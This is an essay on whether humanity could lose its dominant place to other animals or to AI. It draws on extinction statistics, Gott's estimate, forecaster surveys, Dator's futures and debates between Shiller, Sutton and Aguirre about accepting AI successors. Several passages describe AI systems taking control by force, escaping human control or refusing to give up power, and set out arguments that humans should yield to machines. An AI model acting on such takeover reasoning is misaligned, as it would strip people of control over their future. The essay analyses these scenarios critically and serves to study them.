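Mammal species usually last a million years or two. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* analyses more than 3,000 fossil species from North America over the past 66 million years and gives an average of about 2.3 million years. *Parting ways* gives 1.6 to 2.3 million years for mammals of the same era, and a table in *Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* gives 1 million for mammals in general. Some of these species changed until palaeontologists gave them a new name, rather than dying out. If humans ended this way, their own descendants would succeed them.

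*Homo sapiens* is between 200,000 and 315,000 years old, depending on which fossils count. That is young for a mammal species, but its age is weak evidence about its near future. A species with an average lifespan of 2 million years and a constant risk of extinction has only a 0.05 per cent chance of dying out in any given thousand years.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's own survival to limit the natural risk. If the chance of extinction each year is m, the chance of surviving for t years is approximately

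e^(−m × t)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore treats any higher natural risk as almost impossible. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would have given humans about a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the paper considers the true figure likely to be lower still. Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it. But if the risk had been very high, the lucky survivors would probably have developed science early and would now see a much shorter past than ours.

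The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or diminished, so it excludes AI and engineered diseases, which early humans never faced. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) also cites Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that could make old natural threats more dangerous.

A change in which group dominates is closer to displacement than the extinction of a single species is. Dinosaurs came to dominate the land some 30 million years after they first appeared. Palaeontologists disagree about whether they outcompeted their rivals or took over after the rivals had declined or died out. Qvarnström, Vikberg Wernström and colleagues looked for evidence in more than 500 fossils from Poland, mostly dung, vomit and gut contents (*Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy*, 2024).

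Researchers found that small omnivorous relatives of the dinosaurs first replaced some other animals, and that large plant-eating dinosaurs spread later, after climate change altered the vegetation. These dinosaurs ate a wider range of plants, including burnt ones, than *Lisowicia*, an earlier giant plant-eater that seems to have lived mainly on conifers. According to *The macroecology of Mesozoic dinosaurs*, the relatives of crocodiles had more species and more varied ways of life than dinosaurs in the Late Triassic, and dinosaurs overtook them in variety only in the Early Jurassic.

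Mammals took even longer, although *Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition* notes that some already swam, dug or glided in the age of dinosaurs. Large plant-eating mammals evolved only after the extinction 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75 per cent of land species, according to *Resolving the relationships of Paleocene placental mammals*.

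In both cases the successors had lived alongside the dominant animals for tens of millions of years before an upheaval allowed them to take over. The record therefore shows that dominance can end, but it does not support the idea that another animal will replace humanity within any period that governments plan for.

### Gott's estimate and when to start the clock

In 1993 the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. He assumes that an observer is unlikely to be looking at it at a special moment, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the observer has arrived during the middle 95 per cent of its existence. At the start of that stretch, one-fortieth of its life has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain. At the end, the proportions are reversed. If its present age is t, then with 95 per cent confidence

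t ÷ 39 < remaining time < 39 × t

Gott's formula gives a species 200,000 years old between about 5,100 and 7.8 million further years. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) states this as a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) compares the range of further years with that for a typical mammal species, 50,000 to 7.4 million. He also checked the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his first paper appeared. It was right about 295 of the 312 whose terms had ended or whose outcome was otherwise clear, or just under 95 per cent.

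Gott's estimate is about extinction, but humans could lose their central position and survive. To apply the formula to dominance, someone has to decide when dominance began. The formula also gives the chance that something t years old will end within the next thousand years, which is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + t).

| Starting point | Age in years | Further years, with 95% confidence | Chance of ending within 1,000 years |
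|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 51,000 to 78 million | 0.05% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 0.5% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 300 to 470,000 | 8% |
| Industry | 250 | 6 to 9,800 | 80% |

Some of these differences are reasonable, because a species can outlive its way of life. But the last two rows are both possible dates for the start of human dominance, and one makes the end of that dominance within a thousand years ten times as likely as the other does. Gott's formula provides no way to choose between them. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different statistics, so the answer can depend on which group is chosen.

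The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that about half of any randomly chosen collection of things will be in the first half of their lives, but denies that this justifies a prediction about one of them once its age is known. The prediction should then depend on how long things of that kind usually last. Gott's formula would give a one-month-old baby a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a day, and a 60-year-old a 50 per cent chance of reaching 120.

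Caves tested the point with his colleagues' dogs. In 1999 he chose the six that were over ten years old and offered Gott two-to-one odds on a $1,000 bet that each would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50 per cent chance of living that long. Gott refused the bets, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. He replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his formula should be used on the whole group or on a dog chosen from it at random.

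Caves concludes that the formula is suitable only when nobody can identify a relevant timescale. Gott can fairly say that nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. But people do have information relevant to displacement by AI, including how quickly AI systems are improving and how much they still depend on human workers, and it is a much better guide than the age of farming.

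The assumption that humans are typically placed among all intelligent beings can even count against displacement. An essay published by Edge argues that humans are unlikely to be among the first of all the intelligent beings that will ever live on Earth, and so are unlikely to be replaced by a far larger or longer-lasting machine civilisation. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if 100 trillion intelligent machines followed them, everyone alive today would be among roughly the first 0.1 per cent.

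That reasoning depends on counting machines as observers of the same kind as people, which is another choice of reference class. It also gives no reason to doubt a future in which a few AI systems take control, because humans would still make up most of the observers. The essay concedes that people ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by the same method.

### Low probabilities and lasting losses

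An unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would last long enough. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss lasting a million years amounts to an average of 1,000 years of loss, ten times as much as a certain loss lasting a century. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, use this reasoning to argue for preventing human extinction.

The conclusion depends on how much the distant future counts. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before, an endless loss counts as about 100 years of loss at today's value. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss then counts as a tenth of a year, while the certain century of harm counts as about 63 years.

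Baum and colleagues list other moral disagreements that affect the answer. Some theories value the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, others the average, and others only the interests of people who already exist. Some also count the welfare of animals. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion farm animals in 2012, so someone who gives great weight to animal suffering might welcome a successor that closed the factory farms.

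Displacement also covers outcomes of very different severity. Exclusion would kill everyone, whereas people might live comfortably for millennia after a demotion. The argument from stakes is therefore strongest for exclusion and for any irreversible loss of control that left people badly off. Even then, a planner needs some evidence that the outcome could happen and that acting now would make it less likely. Without that requirement, the same argument would justify preparing defences against the man-eating octopuses Wells imagined.

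### Objections to using the premise

A vivid story can seem more probable than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first description covers every flood that fits the second. People may overestimate the chance of giant rats or rebellious machines displacing humanity for the same reason.

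People who use scenarios can reply that a scenario needs only to be plausible to be useful for testing plans. That is enough reason to include displacement among the scenarios. For example, a country might ask whether it could still run its electricity grid if it had to switch off every AI system. If the answer is no, it has found a weakness without estimating how likely displacement is. But deciding how much to spend on the weakness does require a probability. If a precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $1 billion, the precaution is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points.

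Critics can also object that the displacement scenario, like Carlsmith's argument about AI, depends on many assumptions. It can be improbable that all of them hold, even if each is likely.

The usual reply is that displacement could happen by several routes, and only one has to succeed. Five independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give a total of nearly 10 per cent. This reasoning works fairly well for AI, because systems might take control by force, spread beyond human control or be given control through delegation. These routes all need very capable systems, so they aren't fully independent and the total would be somewhat lower. The reasoning works badly for animals, because crows, apes and rats all need humans to disappear first and may all face the same hard steps on the way to technology, so they don't count as three independent routes.

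A more serious complaint is that no observation could refute the claim that something will replace humanity one day. If humans are still dominant in 10,000 years, a believer can wait longer. Displacement does not have to be refutable to serve as a scenario premise, since nobody is asserting that it will happen. But anyone who wants others to act on it should say what would change their mind. For AI, they could state in advance that they would worry less if, by 2036, no AI system could run a company for a year without people correcting it, or if governments had repeatedly reversed AI decisions without difficulty. An equivalent test for rats would take longer than a human lifetime.

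ÓhÉigeartaigh reports critics' concern that focusing on human extinction draws attention away from catastrophes that people, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples, already face. Some critics add that treating humanity as a single agent hides who causes the dangers and who suffers from them. Others fear that governments could use the risk of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

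Many precautions against losing control to AI would help people now. A right to have a human official review an automated welfare decision protects claimants today and keeps officials able to overrule machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that a civilisation that dealt well with pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage would be better prepared for threats to its survival. But this reply covers only measures with both benefits, so it does not address the worry that emergency powers could themselves take control away from most people. Public money spent guarding against a future species of intelligent rat would have no present benefit.

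### What forecasters have estimated

Most published forecasts concern extinction or catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review describes a survey, published in 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. The median estimate was 5 per cent when the question asked about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans. It was 10 per cent when the question specified that people's inability to control AI was the cause, even though the broader question already included that outcome.

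Others have given very different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while forecasters with unusually good records on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and that the total risk from all causes was about one in six. He meant these figures only as a guide to the order of magnitude. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophes put the risk of human extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent.

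ÓhÉigeartaigh calls such figures subjective and thinks it reasonable to see them as partly guesswork, because there is no record of similar events to work from. The figures also predate the AI systems and security incidents of 2026. The forecasters' wide disagreement is good evidence that informed people do not regard the danger as absurd, but it gives little support to any particular number.

None of these figures is the probability of displacement. Extinction by an engineered disease would leave the centre vacant, perhaps for millions of years. If AI killed everyone and then broke down because nobody repaired the power stations, it would not have taken humanity's place either. The phrase "equally bad" also excludes a peaceful handover after which people lived well but were no longer in charge.

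The chance of displacement could therefore be lower or higher than the chance of catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might see a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, including a 3 per cent chance of one after which AI systems would keep running the planet, and a 10 per cent chance of a comfortable handover without a catastrophe. Her estimate for displacement by AI would be 13 per cent, higher than her 5 per cent for catastrophe.

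### Why animals and AI need separate plans

A single probability of displacement would be useless to a planner because the timescales for displacement by animals and by AI are so different. Even if humans died out tomorrow, another animal would probably need millions of years to take humanity's place, and no present institution can plan that far ahead. Displacement by AI could matter within decades, and its likelihood depends heavily on what companies and governments do before then.

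The two routes also affect each other, which adding their probabilities together would hide. An engineered disease that killed every human would open the way for other animals but end the AI route if the machines still needed people. Harling pointed out that self-sustaining AI systems would probably keep other animals out.

For animals, a sensible plan would mostly involve things people already have reasons to do, such as protecting great apes and keeping a wide range of species alive. Animal scenarios are more useful for thinking about what humans would leave behind than for setting policy. For AI, planners can choose measurements now, such as the share of major decisions that people still review, and decide the level at which they would restrict AI systems' access to money, computers or weapons. They need to agree on that level while people can still enforce the restrictions.

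## How the premise relates to transformation-type futures

Planners who want to include displacement usually start from an existing set of scenarios. Many futurists use four devised by Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii. The last is transformation, in which technology changes the basic form of humanity, society or life. Humans could lose their central place in any of the four futures, although displacement seems to belong under transformation. They could also keep that place through a complete transformation.

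### How Dator arrived at four futures

Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls that he began by looking for the one true future that good data and models would let him predict. He gave up because he kept finding forecasts that contradicted each other but made sense to anyone who accepted their premises. He then began collecting forecasts, which he calls images of the future, from company plans, politicians' statements, laws, science fiction, opinion polls, his students and the last chapters of books. He decided that nearly all of them fell into four groups.

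In Dator's growth future, the economy keeps expanding, which he describes as the official view of all modern governments. Collapse can come from any cause and ranges from a new dark age to human extinction. In discipline, people give up endless growth because it destroys things they value or the planet cannot support it, and they organise their lives around religious, cultural or natural values. In transformation, technologies such as AI and genetic engineering give humanity "a new 'posthuman' form, on an entirely artificial Earth", and intelligent life spreads into the solar system.

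Each of Dator's categories rests on a different idea of how the world works, so forecasts of fast and slow growth belong in the same category. Dator does not rank the categories as best or worst cases, since some people would welcome the end of the economic rat race. In his workshops, each group imagines living in one of the futures, sometimes in a decorated room with actors, and then decides what to do now to bring it about or prevent it.

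For a class at the International Space University in Strasbourg, Dator wrote a short version of each future. In the transformation version, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work, and "Humans are just one intelligence among many others", though only humans have feelings or a soul. The old political and economic systems no longer matter, but a few human groups keep them going in remembrance of the past. Dator does not specify who makes the large decisions, but this looks like demotion because production governs itself and the institutions through which people might object survive mainly as a way to remember the past.

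### Whether the four are equally likely

Dator claims that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, and that people should therefore consider them equally seriously. He gives no argument that they are equally probable. The number of categories depends on how he sorted other people's ideas, and a different sorting would produce different odds. In Strasbourg he used five futures, two of them versions of growth. If those five were equally likely, growth would have a 40 per cent chance instead of 25.

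The phrase "in the long run" causes another difficulty, because one future can follow another. In Dator's Strasbourg version of discipline, small self-sufficient communities form after a short collapse, so both futures happen. But no human future can follow extinction, which he includes under collapse. Even a small risk in each century would eventually make extinction almost certain.

The claim is more useful as a rule for running workshops. Dator finds that most people expect whatever is happening now to continue, so giving each future equal time corrects for that bias. The rule requires only that none of the four futures has a negligible probability. In his own exercise, Dator asks each group how probable its future is, which would be a strange question if the answer were always one in four. His scheme doesn't support giving transformation a 25 per cent chance, and it gives even less support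 for applying that figure to displacement, which is only one possible result of transformation.

### When a world run by AI counts as human

Baum and colleagues classify the paths that civilisation could take over its whole existence as status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation or astronomical, in which civilisation spreads beyond the Earth. They think the status quo is unlikely to last. A path can belong to more than one class, as when a new technology causes a catastrophe. They have no separate class for discipline, and they give space settlement its own class, whereas Dator includes it in transformation.

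Baum and colleagues illustrate transformation with three technologies: manufacturing that places individual atoms, biotechnology that makes people far more capable, and AI that surpasses people in important respects. These technologies could also be combined. For example, human minds copied into computers might experience thousands of years within a few calendar years. The researchers add that technology might replace humanity "with something superior", a possibility they expect to be controversial.

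One definition of human civilisation is "any civilization that traces to the current human population", which would include one led by robots. People will probably evolve into another species over very long periods anyway, and with this definition researchers don't have to keep asking whether a civilisation is still human.

Oddly, it also implies that human civilisation would continue if AI systems killed everyone, then ran the planet and did science for a million years, because humans had built those systems. Yet Baum and colleagues also list runaway AI among the risks of human extinction, after which they expect population and quality of life to fall to zero. Anyone who uses their classes to study displacement therefore needs to record separately whether humans are alive and whether they are in charge, since a graph of civilisation's total size could keep rising when neither is true.

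### Transformation as social reform

Conservationists use the similar term "transformative change" differently. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, uses it to mean a deep reorganisation of economies, institutions and values to protect nature. A government can support this without agreeing to redesign the human body or give machines control.

In *Co-Emerging Futures*, a paper for the design arm of the electronics company Philips, Brand (2019) calls the path of technological augmentation "trans-mutation" and uses "transformation" only for a preventive path guided by ecology. He also asks what would happen if industries designed first for nature's benefit and treated human needs as secondary. Humans would then take a smaller share of the planet's resources, but they would still be at the centre of the ecosystem as long as they had chosen these priorities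 and could change them.

### Why transformation and displacement are independent

Neither transformation nor displacement implies the other, because every combination of the two is possible.

| | Humans keep the centre | Humans lose the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transforms life | Enhanced humans live for centuries and direct their AI systems | AI systems decide how land and energy are used |
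| No such transformation | Society continues much as it is now | Humans die out in a collapse, and another animal species takes their place millions of years later |

Enhanced humans are the least stable case. People with better memories and longer lives would still be human, but their distant descendants might differ so much from present people that they counted as posthuman. Humans would then have lost the centre to their own descendants without a contest, and nobody could say when, because each generation would have resembled its parents.

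Transformation and displacement are logically independent, but transformation may make displacement more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives transformation a 50 per cent chance, and displacement a 40 per cent chance if transformation happens and 1 per cent if it does not. Her overall probability of displacement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 20.5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from futures with transformation. She would have good reason to study the two together, but she should not treat every forecast of radical technology as a forecast that humans will lose control.

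### Displacement in each of Dator's futures

Under growth, humans would most likely lose their central place by handing decisions over to AI systems. Dator describes a world in which governments and schools exist to keep the economy expanding. Such a society has no reason to keep people in jobs that machines do better, including jobs that involve making decisions. In one of his Strasbourg versions of growth, global corporations are the real rulers, and more people than ever are well off, but a vast underclass has little or no work. Humans still hold the centre in that world because they own the corporations. If the owners gradually left their decisions to AI systems, humans would lose the centre while the economy kept growing.

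A collapse that killed everyone would leave the centre vacant, but a smaller one might protect humans from displacement. Baum and colleagues report estimates of 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest isolated population that could survive for many generations. Survivors might be few and poor, but no other species would be ready to replace them. They might also be unable to build AI. Baum and colleagues think industry might not return, since it developed independently only once, in Britain, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But survivors could use water power and metal from ruined cities, so the collapse might only delay AI.

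Discipline could protect human control if people agreed to limit AI, but the limits could also extend far beyond AI. Critical Muslim's *4 Earths* describes a version called Dark Mountain, in which three million people live as hunter-gatherers around 2200 and their customs suppress new technology. The article describes this future as possible but improbable. Humans would have given up most of their influence over other life without passing it to another species or AI, and only they could take it back, as long as they remembered how. A disciplined society could also lose control to AI if it appointed an AI system to enforce its limits and then could not overrule it.

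Transformation futures allow the widest range of outcomes. AI systems could take control or be given it, enhanced humans could keep it, and a merger would make humans part of whatever held the centre.

### Malaska's future beings and Lovelock's Novacene

In a speech in Brisbane in 1997, the Finnish futurist Pentti Malaska described several kinds of being that might share the future with people. Cordeiro (2003), in *Future Life Forms among Posthumans*, lists them:

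- Bio-orgs are biological organisms such as present humans, living on Earth.
- Cyborgs combine human biology with technology and live on Earth or in nearby space.
- Silorgs are humanlike beings made by coding artificial DNA onto silicon compounds, mainly for outer space.
- Symborgs are living programs that are conscious of themselves, reproduce themselves and inhabit the internet.

Above them all, Malaska placed a global mind, a wise and superior intelligence that he named the "Grand Pa'&Ma' Internet".

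His classes are most useful for showing where such beings would live, which matters because competition depends on how far their needs overlap with ours. Silorgs mining asteroids would need little that people use, whereas symborgs would need computers and electricity on Earth. The classes are less useful for judging who would be in charge. Cordeiro also reports the Australian economist Paul Wildman's claim that about 12 per cent of Americans were already incipient cyborgs because they had pacemakers, artificial joints or similar devices, but having such a device does not reduce human control of the planet.

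The British scientist James Lovelock long argued that living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system, which he called Gaia, that keeps the Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that a new kind of being would dominate a coming age, which he called the Novacene. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), a text adapted from the book, calls these beings "cyborgs" and describes them as intelligent beings that have designed and built themselves from earlier AI systems. They need not contain any flesh, so they are closer to symborgs or robots than to Malaska's cyborgs.

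Lovelock's cyborgs would become thousands and later millions of times more intelligent than people, and would see humans much as humans see plants. He suggests that they might exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, and that people should think of themselves as something like pets. He still expects peace, because the Sun is growing hotter and the cyborgs would need living things to help keep the Earth cool. Humans would no longer be at the centre, but the planet would remain alive, unlike Dator's entirely artificial Earth.

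The argument is a stronger case for the survival of forests and ocean algae than for the survival of people, because the processes that cool the Earth could continue without us. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock described humanity as contributing more through intelligence than through metabolism, but intelligence is the one contribution that much more intelligent machines could make without us.

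Lovelock himself also limited this promise, writing that the cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least". According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, the book considers whether cyborgs might ask why they should stay on Earth, and whether electronic light collectors could replace photosynthesis. If they could, the cyborgs would lose their main reason to protect living things. His forecast of a peaceful age is therefore most convincing for its early years, before the cyborgs could build substitutes.

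### Why one outcome can be a success or a catastrophe

Suppose the last human dies peacefully in old age in 2500, while billions of AI systems go on exploring, making art and looking after the Earth. A biologist would record the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, but human civilisation would be flourishing under the definition that Baum and colleagues use. People who agree on all these events could therefore still disagree about whether to mourn.

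They might disagree about whether the machines feel anything, or about how the change happened. A species choosing to have fewer children is morally different from one being tricked or starved into decline. Some people also value humanity for its own sake, as they might value a language, and would regret its end even if something happier replaced it.

People's opinion of the present also affects how open they are to transformation. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and says this makes him open to change. Someone who thought the present was good would demand much stronger evidence before risking it.

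### The case for accepting successors

Hans Moravec expected machines to carry human culture forward without people, and Cordeiro reports that he called robots our rightful descendants. Cordeiro also quotes Marvin Minsky on whether robots would inherit the Earth: "Yes, but they will be our children". If machines inherit our knowledge and continue our projects, humans may have no more reason to resent them than parents have to resent children who outlive them.

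Descent is a weak reason to approve of a successor, however. A child can inherit a parent's library and still be cruel. Parents also do not normally expect their children to take their homes or end their lives, so even a legitimate heir may have to wait to take over. Moravec's comparison explains why people might feel affection for machines, but not why the machines would deserve to replace them.

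In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher makes the more modest argument that human lives could gain meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide that continuation. His argument supports creating such beings, but it doesn't give humans a reason to step aside for them.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should let artificial beings replace them. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of human minds, including consciousness. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty, irrational desires and ageing.

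Most people think it wrong to enrich themselves by leaving later generations a ruined climate. But a change in climate policy changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer from a bad policy might never have existed without it. In that case, the policy has not made them worse off. Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to worse lives than people could have had under another policy. He sees no good way to accept a duty to avoid bringing about worse lives while denying a duty to bring about much better ones when this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us.

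The Earth's land, energy and materials are limited, and in his view artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do. He concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction and leave these resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink over generations, the last people would have artificial companions, and anyone who wanted children could still have them. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but does not claim it is a strict obligation.

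Some people object that human imperfections make life valuable. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings helpful imperfections too. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects building new beings to be easier than repairing old ones, and human bodies would still need farmland. If diversity matters, artificial beings could be more varied than people, and a small community of humans could remain. He also thinks it about as plausible that humans should replace all animal life, since wild animals suffer so much, though this would leave no ecosystem for anyone to be at the centre of.

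The best reason to resist his conclusion is that extinction is irreversible, while people may be wrong about whether the machines are conscious. Suppose the human world is worth 1 unit of welfare a year, and a successor world would be worth 5 if its inhabitants were conscious and nothing if they were not. With a 50 per cent chance of consciousness, immediate replacement is worth 2.5 a year on average. If people instead waited a thousand years, found out, and replaced themselves only if the machines were conscious, the average would be

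0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

Over a future of a billion years, the delay would reduce this value by less than one millionth. Waiting is therefore better even for someone who accepts Shiller's moral principles, provided people can eventually answer the question. If they never can, replacement is better on the same figures, because 2.5 is greater than 1. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must reject either the figures or the idea that average welfare should decide the matter.

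Sutton doubts that humans will have the choice. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, Sutton gave four reasons why succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

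He encourages people to view this positively. He describes a change from living things, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, to designed minds that can design others. He ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to regard the new minds as their offspring or as strangers.

Patel accepted the four steps but said kinship was no reason to feel comfortable, since the Nazis were human too. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that even someone who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask what would replace him. He suggested giving AI systems sound values, as parents try to do with their children without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether any universal values existed to teach, and later said that change should be voluntary.

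This last point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. People's agreement to succession matters only if they can refuse it, and if they can refuse it, succession is not inevitable. The first of his four steps is also weaker than it looks, because countries can agree to limit one technology without agreeing on how to run the world.

### The case for keeping humans in charge

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that humanity can and should refuse to build artificial general intelligence. He defines it as a system that combines autonomy, breadth of ability and intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. Present systems fall short of that level in at least one of the three, and he thinks the combination would let machines replace people completely.

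In his view, a greatly superhuman system of this kind would be a second species and, if it kept developing, "a replacement species". It might treat humans well, but people would have no say in whether it did. He expects many of the dangers to remain even if engineers learned to make such systems do what people want, because companies and countries would still compete to use them.

Aguirre would set hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that were highly autonomous, general and superhuman at the same time would also be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care. People would still have powerful AI tools for medicine and science, but would not let any system combine all three properties. He accepts that humanity might later choose to build something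 more independent, but thinks it should decide this "as a whole" and only once it knows how to do it safely.

Humanity has no procedure for making such a decision. Requiring unanimity would let one person block it forever, while requiring only a majority would let 51 per cent of people give away everybody's position. Sutton raises the related problem that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. Keeping humans in charge might in practice mean keeping a few of them in charge, and limits on computing could strengthen whoever enforced them.

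Aguirre can answer that people can remove a bad government or change an unfair voting system, but could not remove a superhuman system that would not give up power. This argument is a good reason to delay an irreversible step, and it does not depend on humans being morally superior to machines. It is a weaker reason never to take the step, especially if people someday had good evidence that the new beings were conscious, kind and better at governing.

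### Consciousness, welfare and consent

For someone who thinks the value of a future depends on consciousness, succession by unfeeling machines would be a catastrophe, however much science they produced, but it might be acceptable if the machines could feel. It would be hard to tell whether they could, because people infer consciousness in each other from behaviour and similar bodies. A machine trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly without feeling any, and it has no body like ours to support the inference. Even conscious machines could be miserable, so consciousness alone would not make succession acceptable. Baum and colleagues warn that transformative technology could bring more suffering than happiness, in which case a larger civilisation would be worse.

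Judging successors by how much welfare their lives would contain in total avoids favouring beings merely because they are made of flesh. But it seems to treat individuals as interchangeable containers of happiness, so that a happier population would always have a claim to replace a less happy one. Shiller's artificial beings might themselves have to be replaced by happier ones a century later. His ban on force protects existing people, but he cannot derive it from total welfare alone, since a large enough gain would outweigh the harm done to them.

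On a consent-based view, the same future could be acceptable if people chose it and a disaster if somebody imposed it. Sutton and Aguirre both appeal to consent, though they disagree about almost everything else. But people might consent to every step without ever choosing the result. If each couple freely had one child, the population would halve every generation, and 8 billion people would become fewer than 8,000 after 20 generations, or about 500 years. Nobody need have agreed to end the species. The last few thousand people might wish their ancestors had chosen differently, but their ancestors could not have asked for their consent.
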